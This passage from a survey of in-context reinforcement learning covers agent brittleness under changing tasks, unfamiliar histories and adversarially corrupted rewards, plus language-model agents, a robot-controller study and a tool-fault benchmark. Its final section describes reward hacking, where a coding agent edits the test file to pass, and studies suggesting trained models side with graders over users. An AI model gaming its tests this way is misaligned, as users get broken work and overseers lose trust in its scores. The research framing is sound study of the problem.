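Erasing the second agent's memory at the moment of the swap would reduce its loss to about 1 point, so stale evidence accounts for nearly all of that loss. But using history also lets the agent recover, which the fixed policy never does. History also helped in a much harder task, Gran Turismo, where SPARC, which uses its recent history, coped far better with a physics update than the driving agent without memory.

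The third agent's protection lowers its score by about 2 points when nothing changes, and depends on an assumption about how often changes happen. The agent needs four or five pulls to detect a swap, so if the arms swapped every four pulls, it would often act on the previous arrangement. Training on tasks that change partway can thus replace the assumption that tasks stay the same with an assumption about how they change.

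Agents vary in how well they recover when their environment changes. GPT-4o failed to adjust to a new chemistry in Alchemy, even with summaries and hints. OpenAI's robot hand recovered after its simulated physics changed, but at first it failed more often than it did after its memory was erased. Changing the physics and erasing the memory at the same time would show how many of those early failures came from stale memory.

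### Histories from an unfamiliar policy

A history can also mislead an agent when the task stays the same. Researchers often train in-context agents on recorded data, with a different policy producing the records for each task, so the records contain information about the policy as well as the task.

In the cheetah speed task, for example, the records for a target of 2 m/s mostly show a robot running at 2 m/s. A network can learn to identify the target from the robot's speed and ignore the rewards. At test time, the agent has to explore for itself. If it starts out at 1 m/s, the network may infer a target of 1 m/s whatever penalties the agent receives. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this mismatch between recorded training histories and the agent's own exploration as a central problem for agents trained on fixed datasets.

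Bayes' rule shows where the error enters. For a task τ and a history of states s, actions a, rewards r and next states s′,

P(τ | history) ∝ P(τ) · Π P(a | s, τ) · Π P(s′, r | s, a, τ)

The first product measures how well the actions match the policy that recorded the data for task τ, and the second measures how well the results match the task.

Suppose targets of 1 and 3 m/s are equally common, the true target is 3, and the agent explores at 1 m/s for ten steps. Each action is nine times as likely in the records for the 1 m/s target, and each noisy reward is three times as likely if the target is 3. Over the ten steps, the actions and rewards together favour the wrong target by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. The rewards alone would favour the right target by the same odds. Further exploration at 1 m/s makes the agent more confident in the wrong target.

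Ma, Zhong and Wang (2025), in *Behavior-agnostic Task Inference for Robust Offline In-context Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by leaving the actions' likelihood out of the calculation. Earlier methods use a learned encoder, a network that turns the history directly into a task description. Their method, BATI, instead uses a model of how tasks behave and searches for the description z that makes the observed results most probable. In simplified form,

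z* = argmax_z Σ log P(s′, r | s, a, z)

The actions now serve only as inputs to the model, so they no longer count as evidence about the task. The first stage of MIER, by Mendonca and colleagues, identifies tasks in a similar way.

Ma and colleagues report that in simulated MuJoCo environments, BATI interpreted out-of-distribution histories effectively and outperformed other methods, even when the environments were very noisy. Its performance should still depend on how accurate the model is in the situations an unfamiliar policy reaches, which the training data may cover poorly. BATI also offers no obvious protection against false rewards, because its search would look for a description that fits them.

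*Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2022) measured how misleading histories affect performance. For each test task, the researchers collected a history with a policy trained on an arbitrary task, gave it to the agent, and averaged the agent's return over many such policies. Performance generally fell compared with familiar histories, and in the cheetah speed task two earlier methods, Offline PEARL and FOCAL, almost failed to identify the target. The paper's own encoder, trained to discard information about the policy, also lost performance but did much better than those two. A network trained with the true targets as labels had no such loss in the cheetah task, but designers usually don't have these labels.

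Another approach is to limit which history the agent uses. In *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation* (2023), the agent estimates its uncertainty and adapts only to trials that resemble its training data. This avoids misleading histories but doesn't make the agent better at interpreting them. The agent could therefore have little to learn from when the most informative trials look unfamiliar.

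The training target also affects how well an agent handles poor histories. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), compared it with algorithm distillation in Dark Room. The distilled agent did well with expert histories in its memory but worse than DPT with random ones, because DPT is trained to predict the best action however poor the history, not just to improve on that history.

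### Corrupted rewards

DPT still relies on the rewards in its history being accurate. Sasnauskas and colleagues tested it with some rewards falsified, using bandits with five arms and 500 pulls. On a random 40% of pulls, an attacker could add or subtract a chosen amount for the arm the agent had pulled. A penalty limited the size of these changes. Subtracting 1 from the best arm's reward on those pulls lowers its apparent average by 0.4, enough to make an arm worth 0.8 look worse than one worth 0.5.

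To make DPT more robust, the researchers added a second stage of training with 200 tasks, each with its own attacker. The attackers learned to reduce the agent's true reward, while the agent learned to name the truly best arm from the corrupted history. The test used attackers from separate training runs. The table gives the true reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm:

| Agent | No corruption | Attack aimed at this agent | Random corruption |
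|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |
| UCB adapted to corrupted rewards | 15.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 |
| DPT | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| DPT with robust training | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |

The attack worsened DPT's performance by 47.9 points, and robust training recovered almost three quarters of that. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the agent's task prior helps because it encodes which rewards are plausible, which makes implausible corruption ineffective. In this case, strong expectations about tasks make the agent less brittle.

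Under the attack aimed at DPT, Thompson sampling lost 97.8 points and a distilled copy of it lost 84.5, so distillation preserved most of the vulnerability.

Robust training carried over to some kinds of corruption that were absent from training:

- **Attacks aimed at other algorithms.** The robust agent lost between 23.8 and 29.8 points.
- **Larger changes to the rewards.** After training with a size limit of 1, the agent lost 34.9 points when the limit was 5, compared with 58.7 for ordinary DPT.
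- **Random corruption.** Robust training did not help, as the last column of the table shows.
- **Attackers that respond to the agent's past choices.** The robust agent lost 88.1 points and ordinary DPT lost 97.9, a difference well within the margin of error.

Training the agent against these adaptive attackers instead reduced its loss under such an attack to 37.1, but raised its loss against the simpler attackers from 22.8 to 38.0 and its loss without corruption from 13.8 to 21.3. Much of the remaining brittleness thus depends on which kind of attack the agent has learned to expect.

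A second experiment compares these agents with an ordinary learner. It uses a 5×5 version of Dark Room with two goals, one worth 1 point per step and the other worth 2, and trials of 200 steps. Natural policy gradient (NPG), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained a separate policy on each task for 100 trials before its evaluation. Higher scores are better:

| Agent | No corruption | Attack aimed at this agent |
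|---|---|---|
| DPT | 307 | 144 |
| DPT with robust training | 267 | 242 |
| NPG, after 100 trials | 242 | 229 |

Without corruption, DPT scored higher than NPG and adapted within a few interactions, but the attack cut DPT's score by more than half and NPG's by only about 5%. The attackers aimed at NPG had much less training than the others, but NPG also scored at least 237 against the better-trained attackers aimed at the two transformers.

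Robust training made DPT 39 points worse when the rewards were accurate and 99 points better under attack, so it improves average performance only if attackers target more than about 29% of tasks. In the bandits, the loss was only 1.5 points and the gain was 35, which lowers that threshold to about 4%.

### Tests that would reveal these failures

The usual test measures average return on held-out tasks. Each task stays the same throughout, the rewards are accurate, and the history often comes from the kind of policy the agent trained on. Under these conditions, none of the three failures can appear.

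The usual test can favour the more brittle agent. In the two-armed example, as long as the arms stay the same, the agent that adds up all its evidence beats the one that allows for swaps. Ordinary DPT likewise beats the robust version when the rewards are accurate. When the test does include a change, researchers can still miss the brittleness if they report only the average, because the 30 points lost after a swap come to just 0.003 per pull over 10,000 pulls.

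*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* therefore recommends reporting performance before a change, immediately after it and during recovery. Recovery time is the number of trials (or pulls, in a bandit) before the agent's score, averaged over a short window, reaches a chosen fraction of the best possible score on the new task. In the two-armed example, recovery would take about 50 pulls for the agent that adds up all its evidence and four or five for the one that allows for swaps.

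A slow recovery could also mean that the new task is hard to learn. To isolate the effect of old evidence, the survey defines stale-context sensitivity as

S = J(current evidence) − J(current and stale evidence)

J is the agent's return with the given history in memory. The two histories should be identical except for the stale part. That part should come from successful behaviour on the old task, because an agent can too easily ignore weak evidence. In the two-armed example, S is about 29 points, because the agent loses 1 point with an erased memory and 30 with the old one.

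The old task should also return later in the test, because an agent that erases its memory after every change has low stale-context sensitivity but must relearn the old task when it returns.

Researchers can test for a mismatch between policies by keeping the task fixed and changing only which policy collected the history. To test the effect of corrupted rewards, they can change the rewards the agent receives while scoring it on the true ones. Comparing each result with that of an agent without memory is useful because it shows whether using history helped more than it hurt.

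If an agent recovers slowly, researchers can also give it a memory that begins at the change. If it then does well, it was struggling to recognize which evidence to discard. If it still does badly, it cannot learn the new task even from valid evidence, so better forgetting would not help.

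## Language-model agents that learn from their own attempts

The agents in the earlier cases mostly trained on tasks that designers had chosen or generated. A language model first trains to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, including program code, game transcripts, repair manuals and worked exercises, so its task prior covers more kinds of task than XLand or AnyMDP could produce. It can also adapt with fixed weights when a program adds its earlier attempts and their results to its input before it tries again. If a wide enough task distribution removes brittleness, the effect is most likely to appear in language models.

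It is hard to test whether language-model agents learn from their own attempts. AdA's designers could check that no test game had appeared in training, but outsiders can rarely rule out that a language model's training text contained a solution to the test task. Training a model to predict text also doesn't reward it for exploring or for learning from failure, so a score that rises over repeated attempts may have a cause other than such learning.

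### A language model on frozen lakes

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, trained a language model specifically to improve over many trials. They used the reinforcement-learning algorithm DQN to train a small set of weights added to Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights. The tasks were maps of FrozenLake, the ice-crossing problem from OmniRL's tests. The model is given the number of the tile it is on, but not the map, and answers "up", "down", "left" or "right". It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else.

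The training records came from an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trained on 250 maps. Rentschler and Roberts shuffled the trials so that the model could not imitate improvement from one trial to the next, the way models do in algorithm distillation. It had to use the rewards to learn which actions were good. Even when most of the recorded trials were failures, the final score changed little.

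Rentschler and Roberts then froze the weights and tested the model on 50 new maps, three to five tiles on a side as in training. It reached the goal in about 10% of the early trials, and its score rose by about 900% over roughly 30 trials. On 50 maps of six or seven tiles, which are outside the support of the training distribution, it also improved with experience but reached the goal less often. Routes on these maps are also longer, and they did not train a specialist on them, so the residual gap between the model and a specialist is unknown.

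The 900% figure overstates what the model learned from its history. In the first trial of each test, a random-number generator chose every action, and the model's share of the choices rose gradually to 100% by the twentieth trial. The 10% starting score therefore comes largely from random actions, and part of the improvement comes from the model choosing more of the actions.

The researchers forced these random moves because the model did badly without them. Even with them, in most failures the model avoided the holes but walked the same loop until it ran out of steps, and never explored the rest of the map. This may be because its training objective, unlike RL²'s, counts only the reward still to come in the current trial. Rentschler and Roberts suggest rewarding the model across trials as one remedy.

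A sudden change of map gives cleaner evidence of adaptation. After 30 trials, by which point the model was choosing every action, the researchers switched to a different map without warning. The model's score dropped, then recovered almost to its earlier level. Its training records had included such changes, with the map switching every 20 to 40 trials.

Rentschler and Roberts did not compare the model with a transformer trained on FrozenLake from scratch, so it is unclear how much the model's broad text training contributed to any of these results.

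### Attempts matter more than their scores

Most language-model agents get no such training. Their developers put past attempts and their scores into the input, and performance often improves. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores contribute to the improvement.

In the main experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, attempted the same tasks repeatedly. Two of the three task sets, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, ask for a short program, and the reward is the share of automatic tests that it passes. The third, ScienceWorld, is a multi-step text game of school science experiments. After each trial, the researchers stored the attempt with its reward, and the model received up to ten stored attempts in its next input. They compared true rewards with random rewards, no rewards, and flipped rewards, which label the best attempts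 as the worst.

With true rewards, the model clearly beat a version without memory on all three task sets. But it did about as well with random rewards or none. Flipped rewards slightly lowered its scores on the programming tasks, though they stayed closer to the scores with true rewards than to those without memory. If the model had been learning from the rewards, flipping them should have pushed it towards its worst attempts. Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result on ScienceWorld.

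The experiment used 40 tasks per set, so it could have missed a moderate effect. On HumanEval+, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of true rewards over no rewards runs from −5.6 to 13 percentage points.

A further experiment tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on the programming tasks only. Each model received the same five stored attempts in every condition, and only the rewards changed. Of the 360 combinations of model and task, 213 showed no improvement over working without memory. Another 133 improved, but did no better with true rewards than with random or flipped ones. Only 14 did best with true rewards. This classification counts ties as no benefit from true rewards, so 14 may be an underestimate.

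### Why the model repeats itself

Kwon and colleagues also measured how much more likely Qwen becomes to write a particular program when that program is already in its memory:

Δ = log P(program | task, memory) − log P(program | task, memory without that program)

They averaged this over the program's tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. The table shows the result for the stored programs with the lowest and highest rewards:

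| What the memory contains | Δ, worst program | Δ, best program |
|---|---|---|
| Programs without rewards | 0.416 | 0.162 |
| Programs with true rewards | 0.360 | 0.173 |
| The same, but with this program's reward flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 |

A value of 0.416 makes each token about 1.5 times as likely on average, so just showing the model a bad program makes it more likely to write that program again. The rewards shift this tendency in the right direction, but only slightly. Kwon and colleagues compare the flipped reward with no reward and put the rewards' effect at 14% of the effect of showing the program. Comparing the flipped reward with the true one gives about 27%.

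Stronger hints did little to stop Qwen from repeating programs either. With true rewards, 30.5% of its new programs matched one in its memory, compared with 16.3% that matched by chance when it had no memory. Labelling every stored program a complete failure lowered the share only to about 27%, and telling Qwen to try something different left it at about 30%. The order of the memory had a larger effect. Moving the best program to the end raised the rate at which Qwen repeated it from 3% to more than 13%.

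This could make an agent brittle in a way that a policy without memory is not. If a small change to a task makes the usual solution fail, the agent's memory fills with copies of that solution, and each copy makes the agent more likely to try it again. The distilled agents that recovered slowly from an unlucky trial may have had a similar problem.

When the researchers shuffled the lines of the stored programs or inserted an error, the average score on MBPP+ stayed at about 0.24 or 0.25, the same as with intact programs. Using programs written for a different task instead halved the score to 0.12. The stored programs seem to work as examples of what an answer to the task looks like, which is closer to task recognition than to learning by trial and error.

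These findings apply to models that receive raw attempts and scores. Kwon and colleagues tested no model with more than 100 billion weights. In their tasks, the model is also told what counts as success, so a capable model may gain little from being told its score. In a bandit, by contrast, only the reward distinguishes a good arm from a bad one.

A model trained to adapt may use rewards differently. In one of Rentschler and Roberts's tests, Llama's memory held two paths that crossed, one ending in a hole and the other at the goal. To succeed, the model had to start along one path and switch to the other at the crossing, and it did so in all five trials. The reward at the end of the successful path was the only explicit sign of which path to prefer. But the test was small, and flipping the rewards in the trained model's memory would be a more direct test. Greater sensitivity to rewards would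 also have a drawback, since false rewards badly misled the smaller agents trained to rely on them.

Developers can also make better use of the rewards by processing them outside the model. Qwen did better when outside code kept only the highest-scoring attempts in Qwen's memory than when it kept only the lowest-scoring ones. Replacing the raw attempts with a written summary of what went wrong cut the share of repeated programs to about 12%. On ScienceWorld, such summaries did about as well as raw attempts with true rewards. Summaries also helped most of the language models tested in Alchemy.

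### GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller

Controlling a robot gives a language model more direct evidence of its mistakes than a score does, because the model can see when a hand lands in the wrong place. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without further training, to control a simulated two-armed robot. At each turn, Astra receives camera images and the positions of both hands, then chooses where to move them. Ordinary software carries out the movement and reports how far each hand ended up from its target. All text from the trial stays in memory, along with the two latest sets of images.

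Astra averaged a 22.5% success rate across the 42 tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark. The best of 40 policies trained for robot control averaged 19.3%, but those policies did not receive the written task descriptions that Astra did. GPT-5.5 scored 0.9% with the same setup as Astra, so broad training on text does not by itself produce a capable robot controller.

To look for adaptation within a trial, Zhang and colleagues changed the robot's cameras or movements without explaining the change. They used eight layouts of a task in which the robot lifts a named object at least 10 cm, with one trial per layout and change:

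| Change | Successes out of 8 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Camera images upside down | 8 |
| Camera images mirrored left to right | 6 |
| Head camera switched off | 6 |
| Only the right wrist camera working | 3 |
| Random error averaging 10 cm in every movement | 3 |
| Signs of all position coordinates reversed | 4 |

Astra clearly corrected itself in some successful trials. With mirrored images, it worked out that the right arm was the one beside the scissors and switched to it. With reversed coordinates, it wrote on its fifth turn that it had confused forward and back. The software rejected its next move as out of reach, but Astra kept adjusting and lifted the scissors on its nineteenth turn. It failed on another layout with reversed coordinates. The coordinate limits in its instructions had also changed sign, which may have revealed the reversal.

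The random movement error changes with every movement, so Astra has no rule to discover and can only keep correcting its position. It succeeded in three trials and failed in five. A constant error, like the one in Lian and colleagues' robot-arm test, would have shown whether Astra could infer the error and compensate in advance.

In one failed trial, Astra needed more time. With only the right wrist camera working, it spent 15 turns examining the wrong objects on one layout and failed to lift the corkscrew. When the researchers repeated the trial with a larger budget, Astra searched with one arm, grasped with the other and succeeded after 38 turns. Its instructions had suggested using an idle arm's camera this way.

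The success counts are weak evidence about how much each change matters. The researchers chose these eight layouts because Astra had already solved them, but it solved only 42 of 50 layouts of this task overall. A second run without any change might have produced a failure or two, so a score of six out of eight is little evidence that a change hurt performance. The researchers also did not erase Astra's memory partway through a trial, as OpenAI had done with its robot hand, so some of the successes may reflect ordinary feedback control or robustness that Astra already had rather than in-context adaptation.

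Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one successful demonstration of each task, recorded in a different layout. In a comparison of 340 matched trials, its success rate fell from 22.9% without a demonstration to 17.9% with images and hand positions, and to 12.9% with a written account. On the 15 tasks that Astra had never solved in the matched trials, it succeeded twice in 150 attempts with the images and never with the written account. The researchers suggest that Astra may have copied positions that were right only in the demonstration's layout, or that it already understood the tasks but lacked the precision to carry them out. AdA's demonstrations had a similar limit.

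On real robots, Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, and the researchers stopped the tests.

### Training on some faults and testing on others

Instead of relying on a model to adapt, developers can train it on the faults it is likely to meet. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tried this with language models that call software tools, such as a function that looks up a bank balance. Their benchmark contains 199 requests and 22 kinds of fault in four groups. Across 21 models, the average loss of accuracy varied widely between the groups:

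| Group | Example of a fault | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A typing error in the user's request | Under 5 |
| Action | A faulty duplicate of the right tool | 10 to 20 |
| Reward | A misleading tool name or description | About 40 |
| Transition | A time-out after the first call | About 30 |

The "reward" faults change the names and descriptions that a model uses to choose between tools, including statements about cost and speed. They do not alter any reward signal. Larger models were not consistently better at handling these faults or the transition faults.

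Zhou and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on examples with faults. A model trained only on clean examples scored 18.8% under reward faults. Training on observation and action faults raised the score to 23.0%, and including reward faults as well, without enlarging the training set, raised it to 30.3%.

Robustness therefore carried over to a kind of fault the model had not practised on, but direct practice added more. The 7.3-point gain is more reliable than the 4.2-point gain because the models compared differed only in the faults they trained on. The 4.2-point gain comes from a comparison with an existing public model trained on different examples. Most of the brittleness remained. Even after practising on reward faults, the model scored 34.5 points lower under them than on clean requests, compared with 45 points lower for the model trained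 only on clean examples.

Some of the gain may come from learning the benchmark's conventions. In one example, a user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the model calls a tool named "country_info.capital", which is correct on the clean version. The altered version adds "cou_info.cap" and accepts only that tool. Zhou and colleagues say that the added tool's description identifies it as the right choice, but a model could also learn from such examples to prefer abbreviated names, which would raise its score on this benchmark and might hurt its performance elsewhere.

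In most of these tests the model answers once, so they measure robustness that training put into the weights. Under transition faults, the model instead receives an error message and gets another turn. A model trained on the other three groups but not on transition faults lost 23.1 points under them, compared with 31.5 for the model trained on clean examples.

The main difference was that the model gave up less often. Failures in which it made no further call fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 460. Trying again works well when the fault disappears after one call, as it does in this test. In a separate test of a model trained on clean examples, accuracy after a time-out dropped from 47.7% to 14.6% when the time-out could recur up to three times.

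### Skills and aims

The residual gap measures reward, so an agent can adapt well by that measure and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a programming agent earns reward whenever its program passes a set of tests. In one project it can pass only by writing working code, but in another it can also edit the file that contains the tests. An agent that is good at discovering what brings reward may find this loophole within a few attempts. Its score will then rise and the residual gap will close, just as they would if the program worked, but the user will get a broken program.

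More varied training could make reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment, while a trick for one game earns reward only in that game. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can likewise come to dominate if training is varied enough, even if it is rare at the start. Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that their grader favoured one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training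 sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.
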